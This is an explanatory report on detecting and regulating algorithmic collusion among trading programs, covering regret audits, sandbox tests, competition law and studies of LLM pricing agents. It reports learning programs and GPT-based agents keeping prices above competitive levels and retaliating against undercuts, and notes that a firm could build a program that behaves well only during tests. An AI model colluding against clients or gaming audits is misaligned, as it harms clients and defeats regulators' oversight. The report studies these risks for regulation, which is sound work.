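A regulator can demand records that trading firms rarely publish, including losing quotes, costs and the programs themselves. Trades and quotes alone may show that a spread is too wide, much as the absence of quotes in odd eighths exposed the Nasdaq dealers. Finding out why requires either a detailed record of how the programs choose their quotes or an experiment on the programs.

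### Measuring the markup

The simplest method is to measure the realised half-spread, which requires the price of each trade and an estimate of the asset's value afterwards. Averaging over many trades reduces the effect of luck.

In the baseline market of Colliard and colleagues, two programs that both ask 5.0 for an asset worth 2 on average have a quoted half-spread of 3.0. Clients buy about 42% of the time when the asset is worth 4 and about 16% of the time when it is worth 0. A purchase therefore raises the asset's expected value from 2 to about 2.90, which makes the adverse-selection cost 0.90:

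realised half-spread = 3.00 − 0.90 = 2.10.

Competition would bring this near zero. Even at the least competitive equilibrium on the price grid, where both dealers ask 2.8, it would be only about 0.10.

The regulator doesn't need to know how often clients buy. In its records, dealers earn 1.00 on some sales and 5.00 on others, and after 100 sales the average has a standard error of about 0.18. An average of 2.10 would stand out. Measuring the markup is easier than learning to undercut it, because the gain a program has to detect is only 0.29 per client, and most clients don't buy.

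In real markets, an asset's true value rarely becomes known soon after a trade. Researchers usually substitute the midpoint between the best bid and ask some minutes later. If they take the midpoint too early, it may not yet reflect what the buyer knew, which would make dealers look more profitable than they are. If they take it too late, unrelated news adds noise.

A regulator also can't tell from a positive realised half-spread what caused it. It may cover handling costs, and programs that punish undercutting can earn about as much as programs that haven't learned to undercut.

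Tests that examine one dealer's quotes at a time also miss collusion that changes only how dealers' quotes move together. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for auctions where the highest bid wins, and the same logic applies to requests for quote. Suppose each of two dealers asks 4.9 half the time and 5.1 the other half. If they choose independently, at least one asks 4.9 in three-quarters of requests, and the best ask averages 4.95. If they always choose the same ask, the best ask averages 5.00. Clients pay 0.05 more on average, but each dealer still asks 4.9 and 5.1 equally often, so no amount of data on a single dealer would reveal the change.

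Comparing dealers can reveal collusion, but honest competitors' prices also move together. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids by 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms to 5%, a regulator would have to ignore any pair of bidders if the correlation between the unexplained parts of their bids was below a cutoff of 0.50 to 0.81, depending on how the researchers cleaned the data. More data would not lower the cutoff, because it reflects real similarities between bidders.

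### Patterns that learning leaves in quotes

A regulator can also look for behaviour that competitive dealers would not show. This requires a history of quotes and the dates of changes in volatility, but no data on costs.

One such pattern is an uneven response to volatility. In Colliard and colleagues' shock experiment, the programs widened their half-spread from about 3 to almost 4 when volatility rose but left it unchanged when volatility fell. By the model's formulas, competitive dealers would have widened theirs from 0.68 to about 2.30 when volatility rose and narrowed it to about 0.04 when it fell.

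The programs' spread is suspicious because it did not fall at all, although it had plenty of room to. A rise larger than the fall is not suspicious in itself, because a competitive half-spread of 0.68 has little room to fall.

To run this test, a regulator could collect dates when volatility rose or fell sharply and compare spreads over the next few hundred trades. Company results would provide some of the dates, since uncertainty often falls after they are published. Colliard and colleagues expect the same unevenness after any shock to profits. With a learning rate of 0.01, profits from the latest 100 clients make up 63% of the estimate for the current quote, so bad news takes effect quickly.

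The pattern is not unique to learning programs. Economists call it "rockets and feathers" because prices rise faster when costs go up than they fall when costs go down, and Colliard and colleagues cite studies of it in both product markets and securities markets. A program that keeps exploring might narrow its spread after volatility falls and still charge a markup. The pattern also wouldn't rule out punishment, because Calvano and colleagues' programs, which also had a constant learning rate and stopped exploring, might respond to shocks in the same uneven way.

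In the experiment with two successive clients, the programs also raised their ask by more than competitive dealers would have after the first client bought. The next table compares the two increases with what the purchase reveals about the asset, calculated from the simulation's parameters.

| | Competitive dealers | Learning programs |
|---|---|---|
| First ask | 2.80 | 4.80 |
| Rise in the asset's expected value after a purchase | 0.70 | 0.89 |
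| Rise in the ask after a purchase | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ask if the first client does not buy | About 2.1 | Almost unchanged |

The programs raised the ask by more than the purchase justified, so part of the rise should later reverse. They also barely reacted when the first client didn't buy, although that is bad news about the asset. Another sign is that the programs reacted more to a purchase when clients' private valuations varied more, whereas competitive dealers react less.

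A regulator could test for this by measuring how far quotes move after each purchase or sale and how much of that movement later reverses. But Colliard and colleagues note that researchers have long found such reversals and usually attribute them to order-processing or inventory costs. The overshoot in the table is only 0.11, about a tenth of the rise, so even a modest inventory effect could hide the overshoot or be mistaken for it.

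*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a more direct comparison. The regulator simulates Q-learning programs with different settings and checks which simulation produces prices most like the real ones, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Programs that have stopped exploring should produce very regular prices. But the regulator must guess what kind of algorithm the firms use, so a poor match could mean either that the firms compete or that the guess was wrong.

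### Auditing regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that measures a seller's internal regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. This regret is high when a seller keeps its price high even though undercutting would be more profitable. The audit doesn't require the program's code or its rivals' prices.

For each round, the seller must record the price it posted, the quantity it sold and the probability with which its program would have chosen each possible price. The regulator then takes four steps:

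1. Estimate how much the seller would have sold at each price.
2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised profit most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible level of the seller's cost, and keep the lowest result.
4. Add a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is below a set limit.

The first step relies on the recorded probabilities. Suppose a dealer in Colliard and colleagues' market faces a rival that always asks 5.0. The dealer's program asks 5.0 with a probability of 98% and 4.9 with a probability of 2%. Over 100,000 clients, it asks 4.9 about 2,000 times and makes about 592 sales at that price. Because the program had a one-in-fifty chance of asking 4.9 each time, the auditor counts each of those sales fifty times. This gives 29,600, the number of sales the dealer could have expected if it had always asked 4.9.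 Its average profit would then have been 0.59 per client instead of the 0.30 it earns at 5.0. The dealer's regret is the gain from asking 4.9 in the 98% of cases where it asked 5.0, or about 0.28 per client.

A year later, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* addressed a flaw in this audit. The original could assess only programs that gave every permitted price some chance of being chosen in every round. A competitive seller that never used certain prices could not pass without changing its program.

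The refined audit fills in missing results pessimistically, so the seller has to supply the evidence that it competes. If a seller never tried a price, the audit assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it tried, because raising a price cannot increase sales. If the seller tried no lower price, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought. A competitive seller can now skip some prices and still pass, provided its regret is low even on these assumptions. But a dealer that always asked 5.0 would fail, because the audit would assume that every client would have bought at 4.9.

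The refined version also lets a regulator estimate the probabilities from how often the seller posted each price over a period, if the program changes slowly enough. This is useful when a firm has kept only its quotes.

However, its simulations showed that a seller charging above the competitive price can pass the test if the regulator allows for too high a cost. Two Q-learning sellers had costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller had an estimated regret of 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. But if the regulator accepted that the cost might be as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. The researchers recommend investigating which costs are reasonable, and suggest that outside suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs entered into it.

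This loophole would be narrower in a dealer market where the best price wins the whole trade. When two dealers both ask 5.0, undercutting by 0.1 stops being profitable only if each sale costs about 4.8. The true cost, including adverse selection, is about 2.90, and few regulators would accept a claim of 4.8. However, the audit assumes a fixed cost, while the value of what a dealer sells changes from trade to trade and depends on who accepts the quote. A regulator could deal with this by applying the same weighting to each trade's realised profit instead of to the quantity sold.

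The amount of data is a more serious obstacle. In the simulations, each run had a million rounds, 19 possible prices and a random price in 1% of rounds. The researchers compared the estimates directly with the limit, but the formal audit adds a margin of error. Under the audit's formula, that margin would be about 150 at 95% confidence. The highest possible price was 0.95, so every seller would fail. Reducing the margin to 0.006 would take more than 600 trillion rounds. The formula covers the worst case, and the estimates were far more accurate than it implies, but a regulator that wanted to penalise firms would need a tighter guarantee. Setting random prices more often would also help, but it would cost the firms money.

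The audit also can't separate punishment from incomplete learning. A memoryless program stuck at 5.0 has high regret because it misses a profitable undercut. Two programs that keep prices high by threatening each other also have high regret, because the calculation ignores the price war an undercut would start. Hartline and colleagues intend this, since they regard any failure to respond well to current prices as grounds for concern. The refined version acknowledges that a seller with a poor algorithm would fail the audit without colluding, but argues that this does little harm because better algorithms are readily available.

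Passing the audit also doesn't clear the algorithm itself. A firm that tossed a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one would pass if the competitive one came up. The audit covers only the period examined, so a regulator would have to repeat it. Xu and colleagues add that it may miss dealers whose quotes vary together. Honest bidders with noisy quotes already have some regret, and coordination did not raise it further in Xu and colleagues' simulations.

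### Testing the programs

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) recounts economist Joseph Harrington's proposal to examine the code of pricing programs and run tests on them. A useful first step is to check a program's inputs, because a program that cannot observe an undercut cannot punish it. The study finds that when firms update prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information the algorithms use to set prices.

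If a program can observe undercutting, the regulator can run a deviation test in a sandbox, a simulated market that affects no real clients. The test requires working copies of the programs and a realistic model of clients and asset values.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) maps all of two programs' responses instead of testing a few undercuts. The regulator enters every possible pair of previous prices and records which pair the programs choose next. Drawing an arrow from each pair to the next produces a strategy graph. From any starting pair, the arrows eventually reach either a pair that leads back to itself or a repeating cycle of pairs.

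In the smallest example, each firm can choose from three prices, so there are nine possible price pairs. Under competition, all nine lead straight to the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, firms settle at a high price, and seven of the other eight pairs lead first to the low price, which acts as a punishment, and only then back to the high one.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' game, with 15 prices. Three graph features, including how many paths pass through a single bottleneck, correlated with the profit index at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The method needs no information about costs, demand or the competitive price. But correlations of this size leave more than half of the variation in profit unexplained, so the graph is better suited to choosing firms for investigation than to proving a case.

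It also misses permanent punishment, in which programs never return to the high price after an undercut. Most arrows then end at the low price, so the graph looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria that the researchers' measure classes as competitive in the three-price game, 27 use permanent punishment.

Programs without memory would also look competitive in the graph. They quote the same price whatever happened before, so every arrow leads straight to that price, even if it is 5.0 and the competitive ask is 2.68. A regulator should therefore combine the graph with a measure of the markup. A high markup with no sign of punishment in the graph or in a deviation test would suggest incomplete learning or one of the innocent causes discussed below.

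The regulator must also test programs against their actual rivals. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs that had trained separately, collusion broke down, so a test against a standard opponent could clear a program that colludes in the market.

Hartline and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind can show that a program is safe. If two dealers each choose from 139 possible asks and remember only the most recent ones, there are only 19,321 combinations, which a computer can check easily. A program that reads a whole order book has far too many possible inputs to check, and the few that lead to collusion may never appear in a test. A firm could also design its program to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. Reading the code is expensive, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little if the program is a neural network.

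Live tests avoid some of these problems. The regulator could arrange for one dealer to undercut by a tick at randomly chosen moments, then compare rivals' next quotes with their quotes at other random moments. If those quotes normally vary with a standard deviation of one tick, an average response of a tenth of a tick would equal two standard errors with about 800 undercuts and 800 comparison moments. The undercuts would give clients slightly better prices, so the direct harm would be small.

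The response is harder to interpret because a competitive rival may also lower its quote after losing business. To distinguish this from punishment, the regulator has to track quotes and profits for some time after each undercut. In a request-for-quote market, rivals may not see the undercut, and any reaction would come slowly, through lost sales.

### Ruling out innocent causes

Even a well-run test can mislead if it uses the wrong benchmark for competition. Onger and Foscari warn that competitive spreads widen in proportion to volatility, so a regulator using a test based on prices could mistake the widening for collusion. Measuring the realised half-spread largely avoids the problem, because competitive market makers in their model earn zero on each side at any level of volatility.

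Inventory risk is harder to remove, because dealers need a profit to compensate for it. A regulator could check whether the markup is just as large when dealers' positions are small and markets are calm. If it is, inventory risk is a poor explanation. Inventory can also distort a regret audit, because a dealer that turns down a profitable trade to limit its position appears to have made a mistake.

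Market power can widen spreads without collusion or error when the best price doesn't always win the trade. A regulator that expected a markup of zero would wrongly suspect the competing market makers in Cartea and colleagues' model of collusion. A regret audit with accurate estimates would avoid this mistake, because none of the market makers could earn more by changing its own quote.

Of the four methods, only tests on the programs can distinguish punishment from incomplete learning as the cause of wide spreads. In the strongest version, the regulator also retrains the programs, once without past quotes and once with longer exploration and averaged profits, and checks which change narrows the spread. The table shows the expected result of each test for three groups of dealers with equally wide spreads.

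| Test | Dealers that punish undercutting | Dealers that have not learned to undercut | Competitive dealers with inventory costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised half-spread | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Fall in volatility | Uncertain | Spread may stay wide | Spread narrows |
| Regret audit | High regret | High regret | May show regret if it ignores inventory |
| Forced undercut | Rivals make it unprofitable | No punishment | Rivals may match it |
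| Retraining without past quotes | Spread narrows | Spread stays wide | Little change |
| Retraining with better exploration and averaging | Uncertain | Spread narrows | Little change |

Real markets may not fit neatly into one column. In the electricity markets that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated, high bids did not consistently fall without punishment, but a regulator that tested only the forced undercut would have blamed punishment for them.

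### What supervisors monitor now

Supervisors are adopting AI themselves, but the uses they describe differ from these tests. Davis (2026) reported on 4 December in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies use AI to monitor exposures and communication. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is considering AI agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgments.

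Monitoring communication suits cases like Nasdaq's, where recorded phone calls showed dealers pressing each other to keep spreads wide. Programs that learn to keep spreads wide do so without exchanging messages, so this surveillance would find nothing. Monitoring exposures shows how much risk a firm has taken on, which helps check the inventory explanation but doesn't measure a markup.

Regulators may not have made learned collusion a priority either. Colliard and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that they knew of no regulatory concerns about algorithmic collusion in securities markets, although regulators had raised such concerns about online retail.

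Supervisors also face the challenge of staying agile while maintaining strong data and governance, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026). At an event in Paris, the executive directors of the EU's securities regulator and its anti-money-laundering authority discussed obstacles to changing how supervisors work, according to Paperjam's *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*.

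An inexpensive first step would be to log each program's random quotes and their probabilities. A regulator could use the log to estimate regret and to study how rivals respond to accidental undercuts.

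## What the law covers and which market rules could help

Competition law in the United States and Europe mostly prohibits agreements between firms, and two programs that learned separately have not made an agreement. A regulator could therefore prove that two dealers' programs punish each other for undercutting and still be unable to fine either firm. The law is even harder to apply to programs that merely failed to learn to undercut. Market rules can narrow spreads without proof of wrongdoing, but the right rule depends on why the spread is wide.

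### Why competition law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Each requires some kind of understanding between at least two parties. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court ruled that a lawsuit cannot go ahead if it alleges only that firms behaved alike. Plaintiffs must also allege facts that suggest an agreement, such as the phone calls in the Nasdaq case.

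Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach an agreement. A concerted practice still requires some direct or indirect contact between the firms. Firms are allowed to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are expected to do. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1993, the EU's highest court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them. That standard is hard to meet when firms use learning programs, because incomplete learning is nearly always another plausible explanation. A dealer could cite Colliard and colleagues' simulations in its defence.

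A cartel is illegal even if its members use software to fix prices. In 2015, the US Department of Justice prosecuted an online poster seller who had agreed on prices with competitors and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee. To hold the firm liable for collusion, however, a court would still have to find an agreement or a concerted practice. A firm that picks a program because it avoids price wars is probably still acting alone, provided it doesn't coordinate the choice with its rivals.

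Cases about shared software fall in between. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their online discounts. The EU court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves from it. In the United States, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, over its use of competing landlords' private data. But in 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same pricing software. That case did not involve pooling the hotels' confidential data.

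Antitrust lawsuits face another obstacle in US securities markets. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust suit because it clashed with securities regulation. Dealers accused of keeping spreads wide could argue that the same reasoning protects them.

### Proposals for closing the gap

The law professor Donald Turner gave the classic defence of the agreement requirement in 1962. He argued that a seller cannot sensibly ignore its competitors' prices, so a court that banned tacit collusion would have to either order firms to behave irrationally or set their prices itself.

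Pricing programs weaken this argument, because a court could order a firm to change its program without telling it what to charge. Joseph Harrington, the economist who proposed testing such programs, has also proposed banning those that keep prices high through reward and punishment. The main difficulty is distinguishing punishment from ordinary competition. If one dealer cuts its ask from 5.0 to 4.9 and its rival follows, the rival may be competing for the next client or deterring another cut. The ban would also miss programs without memory, even if their spreads were wide.

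Another proposal, associated with the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is to judge firms by whether they have successfully coordinated on high prices, rather than by how they communicated. This would cover programs that learn to punish rivals for undercutting them. Extending the rule to every price above the competitive level would also cover incomplete learning, but it would then fine firms whose programs failed to find a profit they would have taken. Such fines could discourage automated quoting, and spreads in Canada widened when a change in fees reduced such quoting.

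Hartline and colleagues' regret audit could serve as a legal standard that covers both causes. It tests whether a firm responded well to the prices it faced, so a court would not have to choose a price. The audit would be hard to apply in practice because its formal guarantee requires far more data than a market produces, and the firm's costs are open to dispute.

Lawmakers can also make agreements easier to allege, as California did in a 2025 law on pricing algorithms. The law lets antitrust plaintiffs proceed without first ruling out that the firms acted independently. This helps when firms have hidden an agreement, but not when they never made one.

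In a market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can examine a whole market and impose remedies if it finds that some feature of the market harms competition, even if no firm has broken the law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can refer financial markets to it for investigation. An investigation can take 18 months or more, during which the programs may change, and it doesn't compensate clients for what they have already paid. Even so, it suits incomplete learning better than a prosecution does, because incomplete learning can harm competition without any firm being at fault.

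US agencies have a less certain route. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. In the 1980s it tried to use this power against four makers of petrol additives, which had independently adopted practices that made prices easier to coordinate. An appeals court overturned its order in 1984 because the FTC had not shown that the practices were collusive, coercive or otherwise oppressive. A firm that uses a learning program to improve its quotes could point to an ordinary business reason.

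### What securities law adds

Market-abuse law targets manipulation, such as placing orders that give a false impression of demand. Two market makers who widen their buy and sell quotes from 99.40 and 100.60 to 98.40 and 101.60 don't give a false impression, because they will trade at either price and the midpoint is still 100. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who collaborate to dominate the supply of an asset and fix its price, but programs that learn separately are hard to describe as collaborating. In the United States, the main manipulation rules for securities generally require intent to deceive or manipulate, or at least recklessness. Either is hard to attribute to a firm whose program learned a wide spread on its own.

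Testing duties come closer to addressing the problem. EU rules require firms to test trading algorithms away from the live market before using them, to be able to cancel all their orders at once, and to review their systems every year. The tests check that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. A program that quotes a wide spread can pass because the market remains orderly. A regulator could add tests for punishment and markups to this duty instead of creating a new system.

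US rules focus more on controls than on an algorithm's strategy. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have limits that stop erroneous or excessive orders. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, proposed a rule that would have given it access to trading firms' source code. Firms objected that it would endanger trade secrets, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2020.

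Best-execution rules require brokers to seek the best available result for their clients, taking account of price, speed and other factors, but they don't require dealers to offer competitive prices. If every dealer asks 5.0, a broker that buys at 5.0 may have met this duty, even though the competitive ask is 2.68. EU firms must also check that prices for products traded off-exchange are fair, but comparing them with the prices of similar products won't reveal a markup that all the dealers charge. The duty can still help indirectly if it leads brokers to request quotes from more dealers.

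Some market makers must also keep their spreads below a maximum. Under EU rules, exchanges set this limit for firms that have signed market-making agreements. Nasdaq's basic requirement is much looser and generally allows market makers in large stocks to quote up to 8% away from the best price. In a $100 stock, a market maker could bid about $92 and ask about $108. The rule was meant to prevent absurd quotes, not to make spreads competitive.

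### What authorities have said

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, has raised collusion directly. He returned to the subject in "Principals and Agents", a speech dated 11 November 2026 in the Bank's *Speeches* feed. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

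Hall had explained the concern about collusion more fully in a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), while stressing that these were personal views about possible future systems. In March 2025, Colliard and colleagues nonetheless knew of no regulatory concerns about algorithmic collusion in securities markets. Hall argued that when programs meet repeatedly, the most profitable strategy is often to cooperate until another stops. Hall drew on Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators, including those that misjudge large orders in noisy markets, and noted that their behaviour made markets less liquid. The speech did not discuss simulations of market makers, for which the evidence of punishment is much weaker.

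Hall wanted firms to test trading programs together in simulated markets, and said that managers would be held responsible for harmful behaviour. Another suggestion was to train programs on the regulatory rule book, using a method the AI company Anthropic developed to make models follow a written "constitution". Firms would then have to check that a program aims to comply with the rules, not just to avoid detection.

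Training trading programs on the present market-abuse rules would do little to narrow spreads, because no rule forbids quoting an ask of 5.0. Simple Q-learning programs like those of Colliard and colleagues also cannot read rules, because their only feedback is their own profit. Testing programs together is more promising, provided the test measures spreads as well as stability.

Hall also cited a survey of trading firms by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM. The firms used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical models trained on past data, not neural networks. Most thought reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, might be promising in the future. This suggests that when the AFM ran its survey, regulators still had time to write rules before learning market makers became common.

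Other statements from the Bank focus on stability. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that existing regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything an agent does. The speech was about agents that amplify volatility by reacting alike, and it did not mention collusion.

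Breeden raised two possible safeguards: automatic market-wide limits on trading, and public-policy goals written into the trading programs' objectives. Trading limits would not affect a persistent markup, because a spread that is always slightly too wide never triggers an emergency halt. Policy goals might reduce the markup if firms rewarded their programs for quoting narrow spreads as well as for profit, but a firm that did this alone would give up income.

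Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they don't show how many market makers use learning programs.

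The US CFTC scheduled a public panel for 28 October 2026 on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. They cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter. Such practices help each firm control its own program, but two programs can produce a wide spread even when both work as their owners intended.

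### Matching the rule to the cause

The table gives the likely effect of eight possible rules, depending on why spreads are wide. Except for the results on entry, tick size and exploration, these are mostly inferences from how the programs work, not from tests of the rules.

| Rule | If programs punish undercutting | If programs have not learned to undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Easier entry | Helps | Helps |
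| Smaller tick | Little effect unless the tick is coarse | Can backfire without more exploration |
| Periodic auctions | Prevent instant matching, but not later price wars | Little effect alone |
| Hiding rivals' quotes | Helps | No effect on programs without memory |
| Publishing winning quotes | May make punishment easier | Helps programs that can use them |
| Required exploration | Untested | Helps if programs also average their results |
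| Limits on shared vendors | May help | Almost no effect |
| Maximum spread | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

Making entry easier is the safest choice when a regulator doesn't know the cause of wide spreads. In the earlier example, where two market makers ask 101.60 and a price cut would end their cooperation for good, each keeps the price high only if it values profit from the next arrival at least 0.47 times as much as present profit. Each earns less from cooperating when there are more market makers, so this threshold rises to 0.79 with five and 0.89 with ten. Algorithms also learn the gain from undercutting more easily when there are more market makers.

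Regulation Tomorrow's *Frenemies at the gates* (2026) summarises a speech in which Rebecca Jackson of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, described specialist electronic market makers as both business partners and new competition for banks. But the Nasdaq convention persisted even with ten or more dealers, and entrants add less competition if they all use the same software.

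A smaller tick weakens punishment mainly when the existing tick is coarse. If the tick in the same example were 0.50, undercutting would mean asking 101.10, which earns 0.25 per arrival, no more than sharing the trade at 101.60. The high price would then hold without punishment. Cutting an already small tick has little effect, because the required weight on the next arrival rises only from 0.47 with a tick of 0.05 to 0.49 with a tick of 0.01.

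### Auctions and what programs can see

In a periodic auction, orders accumulate for a short time and then trade together. If quotes stay sealed until the auction ends, a market maker that undercuts its rival wins at least one auction. On a continuous order book, a fast rival may match the lower price before the next trader arrives, so the undercutter gains nothing. But programs in periodic auctions can still learn to respond to undercutting with a price war in the next auction, which can make undercutting less profitable than sharing the trade. In the same example, undercutting earns 0.475 per arrival in the first auction. If the rival's response wipes out all profit in the second, that total is less than the 0.50 from sharing both.

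Auctions can even make undercuts easier to detect. When two dealers in Colliard and colleagues' market both ask 5.0, a single client has a 71% chance of not buying, so a dealer that sells nothing learns very little about whether its rival undercut it. If an auction pools ten clients while the asset's value stays the same, the chance that none of them buys falls to about 9%. A dealer that makes no sales then has good reason to suspect an undercut, even if it never sees a rival's quote.

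Pooling clients into auctions also does little for programs that learn slowly. Each result is less noisy, so a program needs about 10 auctions to recognise the gain from cutting an ask from 5.0 to 4.9, compared with 85 single clients. But those auctions contain about 100 clients. For a cut from 3.5 to 3.4, the program needs about 140 auctions, or 1,400 clients, compared with 456 single clients, because everyone in an auction trades at the same asset value and pooling them doesn't average out that source of noise. Auctions help only if firms let their programs explore over many more clients.

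The two explanations conflict most over which quotes to publish. Hiding rivals' quotes makes it harder to punish an undercut, but it would not affect Colliard and colleagues' programs, which never used those quotes. Publishing the winning quote would help programs like Guarino and colleagues' improved version work out what they could have earned at other prices, but it would also help programs with memory detect who has undercut them.

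A possible compromise is to publish winning quotes at the end of the day, without names. Programs could still learn from them, while any retaliation would be later and less precisely targeted. But removing names doesn't help when there are only two dealers, because the one that lost knows who won.

### Exploration, testing and shared vendors

A rule that requires exploration should also cover how programs use the results, since Guarino and colleagues' programs learned very little from random quotes alone. Requiring every firm to explore would at least remove the fear of paying for exploration while rivals do not. An exchange could share the cost by charging lower fees on random quotes that narrow the spread.

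Exploration might also weaken punishment. If two programs each choose a random price 5% of the time, at least one price is random in about one period in ten. Programs that responded to every accidental undercut with a price war would spend much of their time at low prices. If they learned to ignore accidents, they would also ignore some deliberate undercuts, making those profitable. None of the market-making experiments has tested whether exploration weakens punishment in this way, and programs might instead learn to ignore small cuts and punish only large ones.

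Required testing can miss incomplete learning if the test is too simple. Colliard and colleagues' program would pass both a test against a rival with a fixed ask and a deviation test, yet still quote a wide spread against another learning program. Regulators would therefore need to let several programs learn together and measure the resulting markup.

A regulator could also require vendors that serve competing dealers to train each client's program separately, and forbid them to use one dealer's private data to set another's quotes. Calvano and colleagues' programs mostly stopped colluding when they met unfamiliar partners, and needed more learning to start again. A vendor that trained programs together before selling them to competing dealers could remove that obstacle, and would have a reason to do so if dealers paid more for software that raised everyone's profit.

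The same rule would do almost nothing about incomplete learning. In Colliard and colleagues' simulations, programs with different settings also quoted well above the competitive ask. Separating the data could even slow learning, because a vendor that sees many dealers' results can learn sooner which quotes are profitable.

A maximum spread limits wide spreads whatever their cause, but the regulator must keep adjusting it. Suppose it caps the half-spread at 0.80 in the market where the asset is worth 98 or 102. The competitive half-spread is 0.60, so market makers can still charge a markup of 0.20. If the possible values widen to 96 and 104, the competitive half-spread rises to 1.20, and a market maker that obeys the cap loses 0.40 per trade on average. It would do better to stop quoting, so exchanges need to relax the cap when volatility rises.

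## What happens when many AI agents trade

A Q-learning program starts with only a list of prices, so it has to discover by trial and error that undercutting is profitable. An agent built on a large language model starts with what the model has learned from huge amounts of text, including discussions of price wars, cartels and trading. A firm can give the agent a goal in plain words, and the agent then reads recent prices, writes some reasoning, and sets a price or places an order.

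This affects both main explanations for wide spreads. Noisy profits should be less of an obstacle, because the agent can work out, without dozens of tests, that a lower ask wins more trades. The agent can also anticipate a price war it has never experienced. If competing firms build their agents on the same model, the agents may make the same mistakes.

### Agents that set product prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested such agents in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. In each of 300 periods, the agent read the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with its notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that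 the competitor was also a program.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One told agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but substantially higher with the profit-focused instructions, which brought total profit close to the monopoly level. The agents reached these prices within 300 periods, far faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs.

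When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit-focused instructions whether a price below the competitor's usually sells more, the agents consistently said yes, so ignorance of this doesn't explain the higher prices.

To test whether the prospect of a price war kept prices up, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes can raise prices, but the agents seldom wrote them. The phrases "price war" and "pricing war" appear in only 239 of 88,419 sentences, and in at most about 1% of the agents' plans, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the markup comes from such notes.

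Agents also tended to lower their prices for several periods after a rival did, which is consistent with punishment. The agents chose these price changes themselves, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a response to a forced price cut would be. The August 2026 version of the study reports that prices were also above the competitive level with the newer GPT-5.2.

### Markets with different models

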